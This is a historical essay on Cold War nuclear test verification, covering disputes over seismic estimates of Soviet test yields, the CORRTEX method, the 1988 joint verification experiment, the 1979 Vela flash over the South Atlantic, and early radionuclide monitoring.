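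The official method changed in 1977. According to van der Vink and Paine, AFTAC's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the method needed a correction for bias, but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet explosion. Evernden and Marsh put the adopted value at 0.2 magnitude units and say the evidence presented at the time supported at least 0.40. They call the choice "bureaucratic fiat" and complain that the government never explained it.

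The Heritage Foundation made the opposite complaint, charging that the Carter White House had ordered the intelligence agencies to adopt a method that roughly halved the estimates, in order to avoid confronting the Soviet Union. The size of the reduction is about right, because a correction of 0.2 divides the estimated yield by about 1.8. The White House may well have welcomed the lower figures. But the need for a correction was already in the scientific literature, so the charge that officials had invented it to excuse the Soviet Union was wrong.

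The table shows how much the estimated yield depended on the assumed bias. It subtracts each possible bias from the recorded magnitude and then applies the Nevada formula. Magnitudes at Semipalatinsk reached about 6.2 in the years after 1976.

| Bias subtracted | Yield at mb 6.1 | Yield at mb 6.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (before 1977) | 470 kilotons | 630 kilotons |
| 0.20 (adopted in 1977) | 270 kilotons | 350 kilotons |
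| 0.35 | 170 kilotons | 230 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons | 200 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons | 170 kilotons |

A low correction made some sense for a military planner, who would rather overestimate an opponent's bombs than underestimate them. But it was a poor basis for accusing the Soviet Union of violations, because although it made the United States less likely to miss one, it also consistently made tests near the limit look like violations. Averaging more tests could not remove the error, because it affected all of them.

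The choice was hard to challenge because the government classified the constants a and b that it used, as well as the yields of most American tests. A university seismologist could argue that the bias should be larger, but could not reproduce the official estimate for a particular Soviet explosion and show where it went wrong.

### The charge of "likely" violations

The Reagan administration made the accusation public. In reports to Congress, it said that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, and officials repeated the charge for most of the decade.

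The Heritage Foundation's best argument that the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit relied on the relative yields of its tests. Waves from different tests at the same place cross the same rock, so seismologists can compare the tests without knowing how much the rock biases their yield estimates. In Heritage's account, the tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests had been near 150 kilotons, the later ones must have been near 300. If the later ones were legal, the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at less than half the permitted yield, which Heritage found incredible.

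Soviet yields did increase after the limit took effect. Evernden and Marsh report that the highest magnitudes rose from 5.8 at first to 6.2 later, about a threefold rise in yield by their formula. With the official correction of 0.2, yields rose from about 110 kilotons to 350, which makes the early tests look close to the limit and the later ones look like cheating. With a correction of 0.45, they rose from about 55 kilotons to 170. Heritage was right that the larger correction means the Soviet Union began far below the limit. But all the large Soviet tests before 1976 had taken place at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, so testers may have wanted some experience at Semipalatinsk before firing their largest permitted bombs there. In any case, testing below the limit at first is weak evidence that a country later exceeded it.

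Heritage also argued that the Soviet Union had a strong reason to cheat because it was deploying new missiles with large warheads. But Soviet designers had less need to break the limit than Heritage implied, because both countries had almost two years between signing the treaty and observing it. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, testified in 1987 that the United States had used that time to test its next strategic warheads at high yield. American planners normally assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same.

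Officials described the uncertainty in a way that made the treaty look almost useless. They credited seismology with "factor-of-two" accuracy, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators on testing, told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a real yield as high as 300. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), another Heritage paper, went further and said that the United States could detect a violation only if the yield was at least double the limit.

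Both statements misuse the statistic. A 300-kiloton explosion has only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 kilotons or less and the same chance of measuring 600 or more, and a government planning to cheat cannot choose which way the error will go. If it fired three such bombs, and the errors were random and independent, the chance that all three would appear legal would be about one in 64,000. Barker could have made a better argument from the bias. That error was shared across tests, so it could have hidden a series of violations if the United States had set the bias too high. But by 1977 the United States had deliberately set it low, so the remaining error was likely to exaggerate Soviet yields.

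Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining yield estimates from different kinds of seismic wave. If Z independent methods are each accurate to a factor of K, the combined estimate is accurate to a factor of K^(1/√Z). When K is two, the combined factor is about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Scientists knew how to do this, but the government did not formally adopt the combined method, and policymakers continued to hear that the uncertainty was a factor of two.

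### What outsiders could work out

Evernden and Marsh set out several ways to estimate Soviet yields from public information. Surface waves with a period of 20 seconds lose little extra energy in Nevada's hot mantle, so one formula works for explosions in hard rock anywhere: log Y = 0.762 Ms − 1, where Ms is the surface-wave magnitude. In 1984, Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University published careful magnitudes for 33 Soviet explosions. When Evernden and Marsh used these to compare the surface-wave formula with the uncorrected Nevada formula, the Nevada formula gave yields three or four times larger. The two sets of yields matched if the bias was about 0.35 at Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 at Semipalatinsk.

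This comparison was open to error because an explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, producing additional surface waves that may distort Ms. Some seismologists thought this had spoiled the measurements of the largest Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh answered with a method that does not use surface waves. Hot rock both slows and weakens P-waves, so they could estimate the absorption from travel times. For decades, Soviet seismological bulletins had published the times at which earthquake waves reached a station at Semipalatinsk, though not the sizes of the waves. These times gave a bias of 0.45, so the Soviet Union's ordinary scientific publications helped to clear it of cheating.

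British government seismologists also published their research. Peter Marshall, of the Defence Ministry's seismological centre at Blacknest, and two American colleagues showed in 1979 that seismic waves travel faster along the base of the crust in regions where P-waves arrive stronger. This method confirmed a magnitude bias of a few tenths but could not measure it precisely at a single site. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) examined every explosion that public seismological catalogues reported at the Shagan River part of the Semipalatinsk site between 1965 and 1988. Britain was an American ally with its own nuclear weapons, so it had no obvious reason to favour the Soviet Union.

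Otto Nuttli of St. Louis University used the Lg wave, which travels through the Earth's crust and so largely avoids the mantle beneath the test site. His studies seem to have persuaded many of the remaining doubters that the bias was 0.3 to 0.4. The methods rely on different waves and assumptions, so their agreement is much better evidence than any one alone.

Evernden and Marsh also worked around some of the secrecy about American tests. The government classified most of the yields but announced the depths of nearly all the Nevada explosions. Judging by the explosions with published yields, engineers usually buried a bomb at a depth of about 450 feet multiplied by the cube root of its yield in kilotons. A 150-kiloton bomb would therefore be about 2,400 feet (730 metres) down. They used this rule to reconstruct the whole American programme, then compared it with the Soviet one.

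Without a correction for bias, the estimated yields of the early Soviet tests looked very odd, with a peak at 80 to 112 kilotons and none between 10 and 14, a range the Americans had tested often. Correcting for a bias above 0.35 made the two programmes look much alike. The correction also cut the estimated total yield of all Soviet underground tests from 59 megatons to 19. This evidence is weaker than the seismology because it assumes the two countries designed their bombs in similar ways, but it shows how much an outsider could learn from a detail the government had not thought to hide.

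Evernden and Marsh, who disputed the official charge, still calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest Soviet tests since 1978, even with a bias of 0.45. Sykes and Cifuentes had put the largest tests close to 150. Evernden and Marsh expected the excess over 150 kilotons to come from the properties of the rock or small errors in the formula, but had not shown this. The treaty allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, since a designer cannot predict a yield exactly, and Evernden and Marsh could find no technical advantage to the Soviet Union in a 175-kiloton test. The evidence could not prove that every Soviet test was below 150 kilotons, but it made tests of 300 kilotons very unlikely.

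Some experts with access to secret information agreed with the academic experts. Michael May, of the Livermore laboratory, wrote in letters that internal laboratory documents showed no evidence of Soviet cheating. Marsh made the letters public in a 1983 article, and Batzel repeated the assessment to Congress in 1985. The finding went against the laboratory's interest in continued testing. The administration chose the most alarming reading available, and secrecy kept the public from seeing how many of the government's own experts disagreed.

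The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Lies that stopped a test ban* claims that officials knew the accusations were false when they first made them. It points out that American journals had published correct procedures for estimating Soviet yields several years before the treaty. This shows that officials could have known the accusations were false, but does not prove that they were lying.

### Congress, the CIA and the new method

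In August 1985, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs and the House intelligence committee asked the CIA's director, William Casey, for copies of studies on how the government estimated Soviet yields (House Committee on Foreign Affairs 1985). In May 1986, Paul Richards, a Columbia seismologist, briefed an intelligence subcommittee after reviewing the available information. The government censored some of the key words in his testimony before releasing it. As Evernden and Marsh fill the gaps, Richards said that the government had recently adopted essentially the main conclusion of a report Evernden had written in 1977.

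In July 1986, Gordon reported in the New York Times that the CIA had concluded that earlier estimates were too high and adopted a new method that gave lower ones. He added that the change raised questions about the White House's allegations. Scientific American's *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987) likewise concluded that American estimates had generally been too high, and that keeping to the limit had restrained Soviet warhead development.

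The published research probably strongly influenced the new method, which moved the government towards a result that seismologists had defended for 15 years. The CIA's review mattered because officials could dismiss a journal article far more easily than a finding by the agency that supplied their intelligence.

The charge continued after the method that had produced it was no longer in use. The president's report of March 1987 again called the tests a likely violation. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that the evidence had become stronger. Asked to explain, he said that the United States wanted to verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was complying, and "Right now we don't have that." By this reasoning, a lack of proof of compliance counted as evidence of a violation, and no improvement in the yield estimates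 could have fully answered the charge.

### American seismographs in Kazakhstan

In May 1986, the NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismographs around the Semipalatinsk test site. The NRDC funded the project, and a group from the University of California at San Diego did the fieldwork, installing three temporary stations. The US government was not a party to the agreement.

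The Soviet Union was then observing its own moratorium on testing, which had begun in August 1985, so at first there were no Soviet tests to record. The stations could still help measure the bias. Waves from a distant earthquake, or from an American test in Nevada, cross the mantle under Kazakhstan before reaching a station there, and their strength on arrival shows how much that mantle absorbs. Evernden and Marsh had called this the ideal way to settle the question, but the Soviet bulletins had never included the necessary measurements.

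After the moratorium ended in February 1987, the Soviet authorities required the Americans to switch the instruments off during Soviet weapon tests. The stations therefore could not detect a violation, and they needed the host government's permission to operate. Their recordings did show that the sites were quiet and that the rock carried high-frequency waves well, consistent with the low absorption that seismologists had inferred from outside the Soviet Union. Both conditions make small explosions easier to detect. A second agreement in June 1987 moved the three stations and provided for two more from 1988.

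The administration's main criticism was that seismologists still had no measurements of Soviet explosions with known yields. Barker told the Senate that they had "no hard data" for their estimates and were extrapolating from tests in other countries. The criticism was fair, and stations that stopped recording during tests could not supply the missing measurements. But the administration was much more reluctant to obtain them by other means. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the work with 12 stations in the Soviet Union, which the Soviet side seemed ready to accept. The White House rejected the plan. In June 1988 it complained of inadequate data at a House committee hearing, where it also said that comparing results from such stations with on-site measurements would serve "no practical purpose".

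The project had a more lasting effect on access. After the Soviet government had admitted one set of foreign instruments, IRIS, a consortium of American universities, negotiated its own agreement. In April 1988 IRIS, the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy began a joint programme of about 20 planned stations across the Soviet Union, with comparable American stations sending data in return. Hansen, Ringdal and Richards (1990) used records from new digital stations in the Soviet Union and China to study Lg waves from explosions at Shagan River. A private group had obtained access that the two governments had failed to arrange in 1979. The Soviet Union had accepted an American proposal for a station at Obninsk, near Moscow, but Washington withdrew the equipment after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

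### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration proposed to solve the problem with CORRTEX, a method of measuring yield at the test site. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the explosion's shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface measure how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave, and a formula converts that speed into a yield.

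CORRTEX had the advantage of not requiring any knowledge of the mantle under Kazakhstan. American staff would also take the measurement themselves. The Heritage Foundation argued that this was better than the exchange of yields in the treaty's protocol, because the Soviet Union could supply false numbers. Its worry was reasonable, although the numbers would have had to fit the surface waves, Lg waves and travel times that foreign seismologists already had. One trusted measurement at the site would also let seismologists calibrate their formula for every other test there.

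Administration officials often called CORRTEX a direct measurement and said it was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, or about 30 per cent. They based this figure on four experiments in Nevada, and it applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in rock types familiar to American engineers. The CORRTEX cable, like a seismograph, measures how the ground moves, and an analyst must infer the energy from that. Van der Vink and Paine point out that an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes a 150-kiloton estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which interval of data the analyst uses. Piledriver, an American test in granite, had an announced yield of 62 kilotons. Cable data from a 4.5-millisecond interval gave yields from 45 to 175 kilotons, averaging 110, while a 3.7-millisecond interval gave an average of 60. Analysts needed experience of similar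 tests in similar rock to know which interval to use.

CORRTEX also could not help verify a comprehensive ban, because engineers can install its cable only beside an explosion announced in advance. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post in the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some people in government regarded the limitations of CORRTEX as "virtues", because work on measuring legal tests took time away from efforts to end testing altogether. His account supports van der Vink and Paine's view that the administration was using verification to delay further limits, though it does not show that everyone who favoured CORRTEX had this aim.

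### The Office of Technology Assessment and the joint experiment

Three congressional committees had meanwhile asked for an independent review. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, published *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* in 1988. The report's advisory panel and workshops brought together Richards, Sykes and other university seismologists with staff from Livermore, Los Alamos and AFTAC. William Colby, the former CIA director, sat on the panel. The panel members did not necessarily endorse the report, but the administration could hardly claim that the office had consulted only people without access to the secret evidence.

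The report concluded that, with good calibration, seismic methods would estimate yields about as well as CORRTEX. It also found that all the past tests it reviewed fell within the scatter expected if the Soviet Union had kept to 150 kilotons. Like Krass, the report treated whether a treaty is "verifiable" as partly a political judgement, so this finding did not mean that the treaty was verifiable in general.

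Administration witnesses told a House hearing in June 1988 that the study was flawed and that nobody should use it to question the negotiations. The Committee on Foreign Affairs asked for technical evidence, but the witnesses supplied none, according to van der Vink and Paine. The chairman added a foreword to the published transcript condemning the "unsupportable and unsubstantiated charges". Van der Vink had directed the study, so he was hardly neutral, but the foreword is on the public record. In 1985 a House committee had been asking the CIA for its studies; by 1988 Congress had a published technical assessment of its own and could ask officials what was wrong with it.

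Relations between the governments had improved too. In September 1987, as they agreed in principle on a treaty to ban intermediate-range missiles, they announced full-scale talks on nuclear testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reported that the talks would begin by 1 December. The conference paper *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* expressed hope that they would settle the question of Soviet compliance and give seismic yield estimates more credibility. It described yield estimation as "remarkably contentious" but said that detecting and identifying explosions near the limit was easy.

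In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans use CORRTEX. The Washington Post reported that the two cables gave about 155 and 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation of the 150-kiloton limit. The State Department said the explosion had been within the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismographs, the kind of instrument American officials had called unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons.

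If the true yield was 140, the CORRTEX readings were 11 and 16 per cent too high, well within the method's stated accuracy. One explosion cannot show that seismology was the better technique. But the episode made clear that any method will sometimes measure a legal test as over the limit if its yield is close to it, which American officials saw immediately when the test was their own.

The secrecy continued after the experiment. The Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of its joint test and of five earlier ones, and a Soviet deputy foreign minister said his government was willing to publish them, according to sworn testimony by the NRDC's Thomas Cochran. The US government refused to release them, withholding from American scientists figures that the Soviet Union already knew. The NRDC and a lawyers' group sued, and a federal court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.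 The American ambassador to the talks declared that the two sides had never agreed on publication, but he did not say whether this was because the United States had objected.

In 1989 the Soviet journal *Atomnaya Energiya* published some of the missing data, covering 96 explosions at Semipalatinsk. For four of the more recent ones, seismologists could compare the announced yields with estimates from Lg waves recorded in Norway, and all four agreed within a factor of 1.3. The sample was small, but stations thousands of kilometres away had matched the accuracy claimed for a cable ten metres from the bomb. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) found a very good fit between magnitudes at the Balapan part of the site and the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

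### Ratification

In February 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration stopped accusing the Soviet Union of likely violations. Its report to Congress said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit, which left open the possibility that the Americans had misread the evidence. The two governments finished new protocols with extensive verification measures, and on 25 September 1990 the Senate unanimously consented to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions.

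The vote did not settle the question of bias. The protocols gave senators who distrusted seismology the on-site measurements they had wanted, and the accompanying resolution supported both continued testing and talks on a complete ban, so almost nobody had a reason to object. Improved relations were probably the main reason for ratification, because the cables, the joint experiment and the American stations in Kazakhstan all required Soviet consent. The Bush administration also wanted approval, and said it would not consider further limits until it had some experience of applying the treaties.

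Open science deserves most of the credit for correcting the yield estimates. Published work had identified the bias by 1971, and researchers in several countries had confirmed it by different methods before the CIA revised its estimates in 1986. But publication could not force the government to adopt the correction, which came slowly through official reviews, half of it in 1977 and a further revision in 1986. The congressional study then made it much harder for officials to defend the charge in public, though the government did not drop the charge until a new administration took office.

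## The flash over the South Atlantic in 1979

Scientists outside government could dispute the official estimates of Soviet yields because they had their own seismic records. They had no comparable records for a small nuclear explosion in the air above a remote ocean. Shortly before 01:00 Universal Time on 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of the kind such an explosion makes. The flash came from somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean, and only the US government had the recording.

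The satellite belonged to the space branch of the Vela programme, which watched for tests that broke the Limited Test Ban Treaty. On the day of the flash, President Carter wrote in his diary that the cause was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016), a collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive, quotes the entry. Burr and Cohen think the flash was a test, most likely an Israeli one.

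US officials told Britain, France and West Germany about the flash within days. The congressional intelligence committees also learned of it early, but officials briefed the House Foreign Affairs Committee only after the press broke the story on 25 October. They had held back partly because they were negotiating with South Africa over its nuclear programme and their allies feared that the news would disrupt talks in London on the future of Rhodesia.

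### Two peaks of light

The satellite's optical sensor, called a bhangmeter, is a silicon photodiode that measures how the brightness of a flash changes over time. It starts recording when the light is bright enough and brightening fast enough. Vela 6911 had two bhangmeters about 30 centimetres apart, one more sensitive than the other.

*The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, a 2017 paper on the flash by Wright and De Geer, explains why a nuclear explosion in air produces two peaks of light. X-rays from the bomb heat the surrounding air to about a million degrees, forming a fireball. As the fireball expands, its surface grows but cools. The growth has the greater effect at first, so the light brightens for a fraction of a millisecond. Cooling then dims it, because the shock front at the edge is opaque and hides the hotter gas inside. Once the front cools further, it becomes transparent, and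 light from the interior produces the second peak. This peak lasts about 100 times longer than the first and contains 99 per cent of the light energy. Lightning and other natural sources may match the brightness or the timing, but not both.

The timing also gives the yield, because a larger explosion takes longer to go through these stages. The 1979 signal dipped after about 5 milliseconds and peaked again at 53, which suggests one or two kilotons.

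No other satellite recorded the flash. Two early-warning satellites with bhangmeters covered part of the same area, but the flash could have been outside their view or hidden by cloud. Another sensor on Vela 6911, which should have located the flash, did not trigger because the light was too weak, so the flash could have come from anywhere in an area several thousand kilometres across.

### The White House panel

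The CIA first asked three scientists with long government experience to look at the signal. They reported in October that it was consistent with a nuclear explosion, although the readings from the two bhangmeters matched less closely than usual. One of the three, the physicist Richard Garwin, wrote that he would bet two to one on an explosion. He also suggested that a larger group of sceptical experts should check whether some combination of natural events could have produced the data. By late October, the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that a small nuclear explosion had taken place.

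Frank Press, a seismologist who had helped set up the worldwide seismograph network, was Carter's science adviser. He appointed eight scientists, including Garwin, to a panel led by Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former director of ARPA. The panel saw classified data from AFTAC and heard briefings from the agencies. In May 1980 it concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", though it could not calculate the odds. One member said afterwards that the panel had started out thinking the odds were four to one for an explosion and had ended up thinking they were four to one against.

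The panel's main reason was the mismatch between the two bhangmeters. Both should respond to a distant light in the same way. If they read 20 and 10 at one moment, and the first reads 20 again later, the second should read 10 again. The panel plotted the readings against each other for the 1979 flash and for 12 earlier nuclear explosions recorded by the same satellite. The early part of the flash fitted the earlier explosions, but the two readings diverged during the long peak. A light source close to the satellite could explain this, since two sensors 30 centimetres apart would respond differently to a nearby object.

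The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. The Vela satellites had recorded roughly a hundred unexplained flashes, known as the "zoo", and the panel thought this was probably another.

Wright and De Geer found two weaknesses in the comparison by reading technical reports from the weapons laboratories and their contractors. From July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault erased the later half of every bhangmeter recording on Vela 6911, everything after about 30 milliseconds. The only confirmed explosion the satellite detected between the repair and the 1979 flash was too weak to trigger the less sensitive bhangmeter. So nobody could compare the long peak with a recent one recorded by the same two sensors.

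Stray light may also explain the mismatch. The electronics cancel out sunlight reflected from the Earth until the sensor triggers. After that, this background can add to the signal or subtract from it as the satellite turns. The effect usually became noticeable after 60 to 100 milliseconds, and the panel had cut off its 12 comparison curves where it appeared. In tests on the satellite after the 1979 flash, the effect started at 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once at 2. A report by Sandia, a weapons laboratory, suggested that an early start had distorted the more sensitive bhangmeter's reading.

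This is a reasonable explanation, but the tests show only that the satellite could behave this way, not that it did on 22 September. The panel had heard about stray light late in its work and judged it an unlikely cause. Its published report does not mention the memory fault. Wright and De Geer acknowledge that classification may have stopped the panel from giving all its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel overlooked the fault or had to leave it out.

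The meteoroid explanation also has problems. The bhangmeters were on the side of the satellite facing the Earth, and 24 of its 26 sides were solar panels. Only a hit on one of the six solar panels next to the sensors could have promptly sent debris into their view, and most of that debris would have flown straight out from the solar panel, away from the sensors' view. A contractor who studied the version with a single reflecting fragment called it "conceivable, but so improbable as to stress reason". Nobody had modelled the version the review panel preferred, which involved a cloud of debris.

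Wright and De Geer overstate how unlikely it is that a zoo event would be about as bright as the 1979 flash and last more than 100 milliseconds. Of 83 zoo events, 39 were dim enough and three were long enough, so if the two properties are independent the chance is 39/83 × 3/83, or about 0.017. They say one such event should occur in every 5,000 zoo events. But 0.017 is about one in 59, which at the recorded rate means one every 16 years of sensor operation, not almost 1,400. They seem to have mistakenly multiplied the 59 by 83, the number of zoo events. Their better argument is that no zoo event on record had an early peak shaped like that of a nuclear explosion on both sensors.

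Politics could have affected the official view, because a finding that Israel had tested a bomb would have threatened the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel that Carter had negotiated six months earlier. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a "white wash, due to political considerations". Burr and Cohen give no evidence that the panel's members slanted their findings to suit the White House. Press had given them a purely technical question, which excluded other kinds of evidence. In February 1980, Ruina passed on information pointing to an Israeli test, which he had received from an Israeli missile engineer visiting MIT. Officials dismissed it as speculative. That same month, Carter wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb.

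### The Navy's underwater recordings

The Naval Research Laboratory looked for the sound of an explosion in the ocean. Sound travels slowest at a depth of roughly a kilometre, and the layers above and below bend it back towards that depth, so it can cross an ocean with little loss. Hydrophones off Chile have picked up 34 kilograms of TNT exploding 16,300 kilometres away, near Japan.

About 75 people worked on the Navy's analysis, and the laboratory sent the White House a report of about 300 pages on 30 June 1980. The Ruina panel had finished its report five weeks earlier and, according to Varona, had lacked some of the data. The Navy's report was still secret when de Geer and Wright (2018) reconstructed its main findings in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, a companion to their paper on the flash. They relied mostly on a declassified letter from December 1980 in which Alan Berman, the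 laboratory's director of research, defended the work to the White House.

Three hydrophones near Ascension Island recorded a strong pulse at 02:43. The Navy estimated that the sound had travelled about 10,000 kilometres, based on how it had spread out. At 1.5 kilometres a second, the trip would take about 111 minutes, so the sound began at about 00:52, within about a minute of the flash. The Navy placed the source in shallow water near the Prince Edward Islands, a South African possession in the southern Indian Ocean.

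The match in time is impressive, but an error of 5 per cent in the path length would move the start by more than five minutes. The direction also needs explaining, because the pulse reached Ascension from the south-south-west and the Prince Edward Islands are roughly 6,500 kilometres to the south-east. De Geer and Wright suggest that the sound bounced off an undersea ridge near the South Sandwich Islands, which would give about the right bearing and path length. They also infer that Ascension received a direct signal, which should have arrived almost 40 minutes earlier, but no public document gives its details.

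The government's scientists disagreed on how strong the pulse was. The panel described weak signals a few decibels above the noise, while Berman gave a signal-to-noise ratio of more than 300, which is about 25 decibels if he was comparing power and about 50 if he was comparing amplitude. The two descriptions may refer to different signals or different ways of processing them, which anyone with the recordings could probably check in an afternoon.

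Varona said the signals were "unique to nuclear shots in a maritime environment". That claim relied on French tests in the Pacific, which De Geer and Wright tentatively identify as two explosions of more than 900 kilotons, each over 450 times as large as the supposed 1979 test. Other acousticians could fairly ask whether a much smaller explosion near the surface would have made the same pattern, but they have not been able to read the Navy's answer.

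### Iodine in Australian sheep

Radioactive debris would have been the best proof of a nuclear explosion, but Air Force sampling flights found none. In November 1979, scientists in New Zealand thought they had detected some in rainwater. An AFTAC officer found their evidence "flimsy". Within about ten days of the first report, the scientists measured the water again and publicly announced that the original samples had been contaminated.

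The evidence from sheep was harder to dismiss. Lester Van Middlesworth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, had received thyroid glands from sheep slaughtered in Melbourne for years, because grazing animals concentrate radioactive iodine from fallout. Nuclear explosions produce iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days and can be identified by the energy of its gamma rays. Van Middlesworth tested glands from three dates in October and November and at first thought they contained none. When he measured them again in February 1980, the faint signal from the first tests had disappeared, as it would if iodine-131 had been present and decayed, so he changed his mind.

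A study by the Navy and the US weather agency found that wind from the Prince Edward Islands would have carried debris over south-eastern Australia on 26 September, when rain fell on the sheep pastures there. The NZ Herald reported that the plume would have passed south of New Zealand. The lack of fallout in New Zealand rainwater is therefore not evidence against such a plume.

The amount of iodine was tiny, as only about 1 per cent of any released on 22 September would have remained by the first measurement on 12 November. Three experts argued for months over how far the signal stood above the background. Van Middlesworth said six standard deviations, Keith Marlow of the Naval Research Laboratory said five, and Harold Beck of an Energy Department laboratory said one. In February 1981, after comparing their methods, they agreed on 3.1. De Geer and Wright found Van Middlesworth's original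 measurements in an archive in Las Vegas and calculated 3.2.

Random noise would produce a signal that strong about once in a thousand tries. But a real trace of iodine can come from sources other than a bomb. Van Middlesworth had found low levels in Welsh sheep in late 1978 and 1979, and had checked whether reactors or slaughterhouse workers receiving medical treatment were responsible. De Geer and Wright considered civilian sources for the Australian iodine and rejected them. They also searched published measurements from the southern hemisphere for other fallout to support the finding, but found none.

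Some members of the panel gave this evidence little attention. Luis Alvarez, a Nobel laureate in physics, recalled in his memoirs that they had quickly dismissed the thyroids and the underwater recordings. Another member, Wolfgang Panofsky, wrote that the thyroid detector had no shielding, so even visitors could affect the count. De Geer and Wright use the laboratory's records to show that the detector sat behind four inches of lead and that Panofsky had confused it with an alarm in the same laboratory. He had visited in person, so secrecy does not explain his mistake. Van Middlesworth had never published the measurements, and doing so would have let others correct the mistake sooner.

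### Which disagreements secrecy prolonged

The government released the assessment that doubted an explosion long before those that supported one.

| Assessment | Judgement | Public access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIA's three scientists, October 1979 | Consistent with an explosion | Summary published in 2016 |
| White House panel, May 1980 | Probably not an explosion | Declassified version, July 1980 |
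| Weapons laboratories and contractors, 1980 | Mostly favoured an explosion | Censored reports, about 2006 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, June 1980 | Probably an explosion | Still secret in 2016 |
| Naval Research Laboratory, June 1980 | Explosion near the Prince Edward Islands | Still secret in 2018 |

There were good reasons to censor the laboratories' reports, which described what the satellites could detect and drew on nuclear weapon design. But as a result, for about 25 years, people outside government who wanted to judge the panel's report could not read the main technical arguments against it. They learned of the dissent largely from leaks, some of them unreliable. When the Washington Post reported a secret South African naval exercise at the time of the flash, the State Department said the paper had garbled two separate intelligence reports. The American ambassador in South Africa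 complained that the newspapers had more information than Washington was giving him.

The panel, the laboratories and the intelligence agencies all had access to classified data and still reached different conclusions, so secrecy did not start the disagreement. Garwin signed the panel's report after betting the other way, and Burr and Cohen could not establish why. But secrecy probably prolonged the argument over the bhangmeters by decades. Outsiders still lack the full set of zoo recordings and most of the earlier nuclear ones. They also do not know whether Vela 6911 detected the Chinese test of October 1980, the last nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. If it did, and the two bhangmeters' readings differed as they did in 1979, the panel's main objection would largely disappear. The dispute over the strength of the underwater pulse has also lasted because the recordings are secret.

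More openness would have helped less with the rest of the evidence, because releasing documents could not strengthen the iodine signal or produce debris that the aircraft did not find. Other possible signs were also weak. A weather satellite measured a burst of electrons about two minutes after the flash, but in the Los Alamos report *Evaluation of Some Geophysical Events on 22 September 1979*, Hones, Baker and Feldman found it "unusually large but not unique".

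De Geer and Wright conclude that the flash, the sound and the iodine together are a strong indicator of a nuclear explosion. An explosion seems more likely than a meteoroid, chiefly because of the shape of the flash. The sound and the iodine add less support than two more signals normally would, because the evidence for the sound comes from a secret report and the iodine is barely above the measurement noise.

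Even proof of an explosion would not have identified who carried it out. Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he had no evidence against South Africa and "an equal amount of evidence that Israel was responsible, i.e., none". On this question, Israeli secrecy mattered more than American secrecy. In February 1980, when a CBS reporter filed a story from Rome that Israel had carried out the test, the Israeli government withdrew his press credentials, and its censors banned the book he had partly relied on.

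## Radionuclide monitoring: from secret air samples to a shared network

Air Force planes found no radioactive debris after the 1979 flash, but 30 years earlier the same method had given the United States its first evidence of a Soviet bomb. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying paper filters to catch radionuclides, the radioactive atoms that a nuclear explosion scatters into the air. A Geiger counter showed that the filters had caught some. The Soviet Union had secretly tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August.

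This was the 112th alert from the Air Force's new detection system, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The Air Force collected more samples, which the Los Alamos laboratory and a contractor called Tracerlab analysed. On 23 September, President Truman announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union. He did not explain how his government knew, and said only that it had happened "within recent weeks".

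### Secret filters and rainwater

Secrecy had a clear purpose at first because, according to Burr (2009), Soviet leaders did not know that the United States had such a system. But they learned how it worked from spies at the British Embassy, and after that the secrecy mainly kept the information from everyone else.

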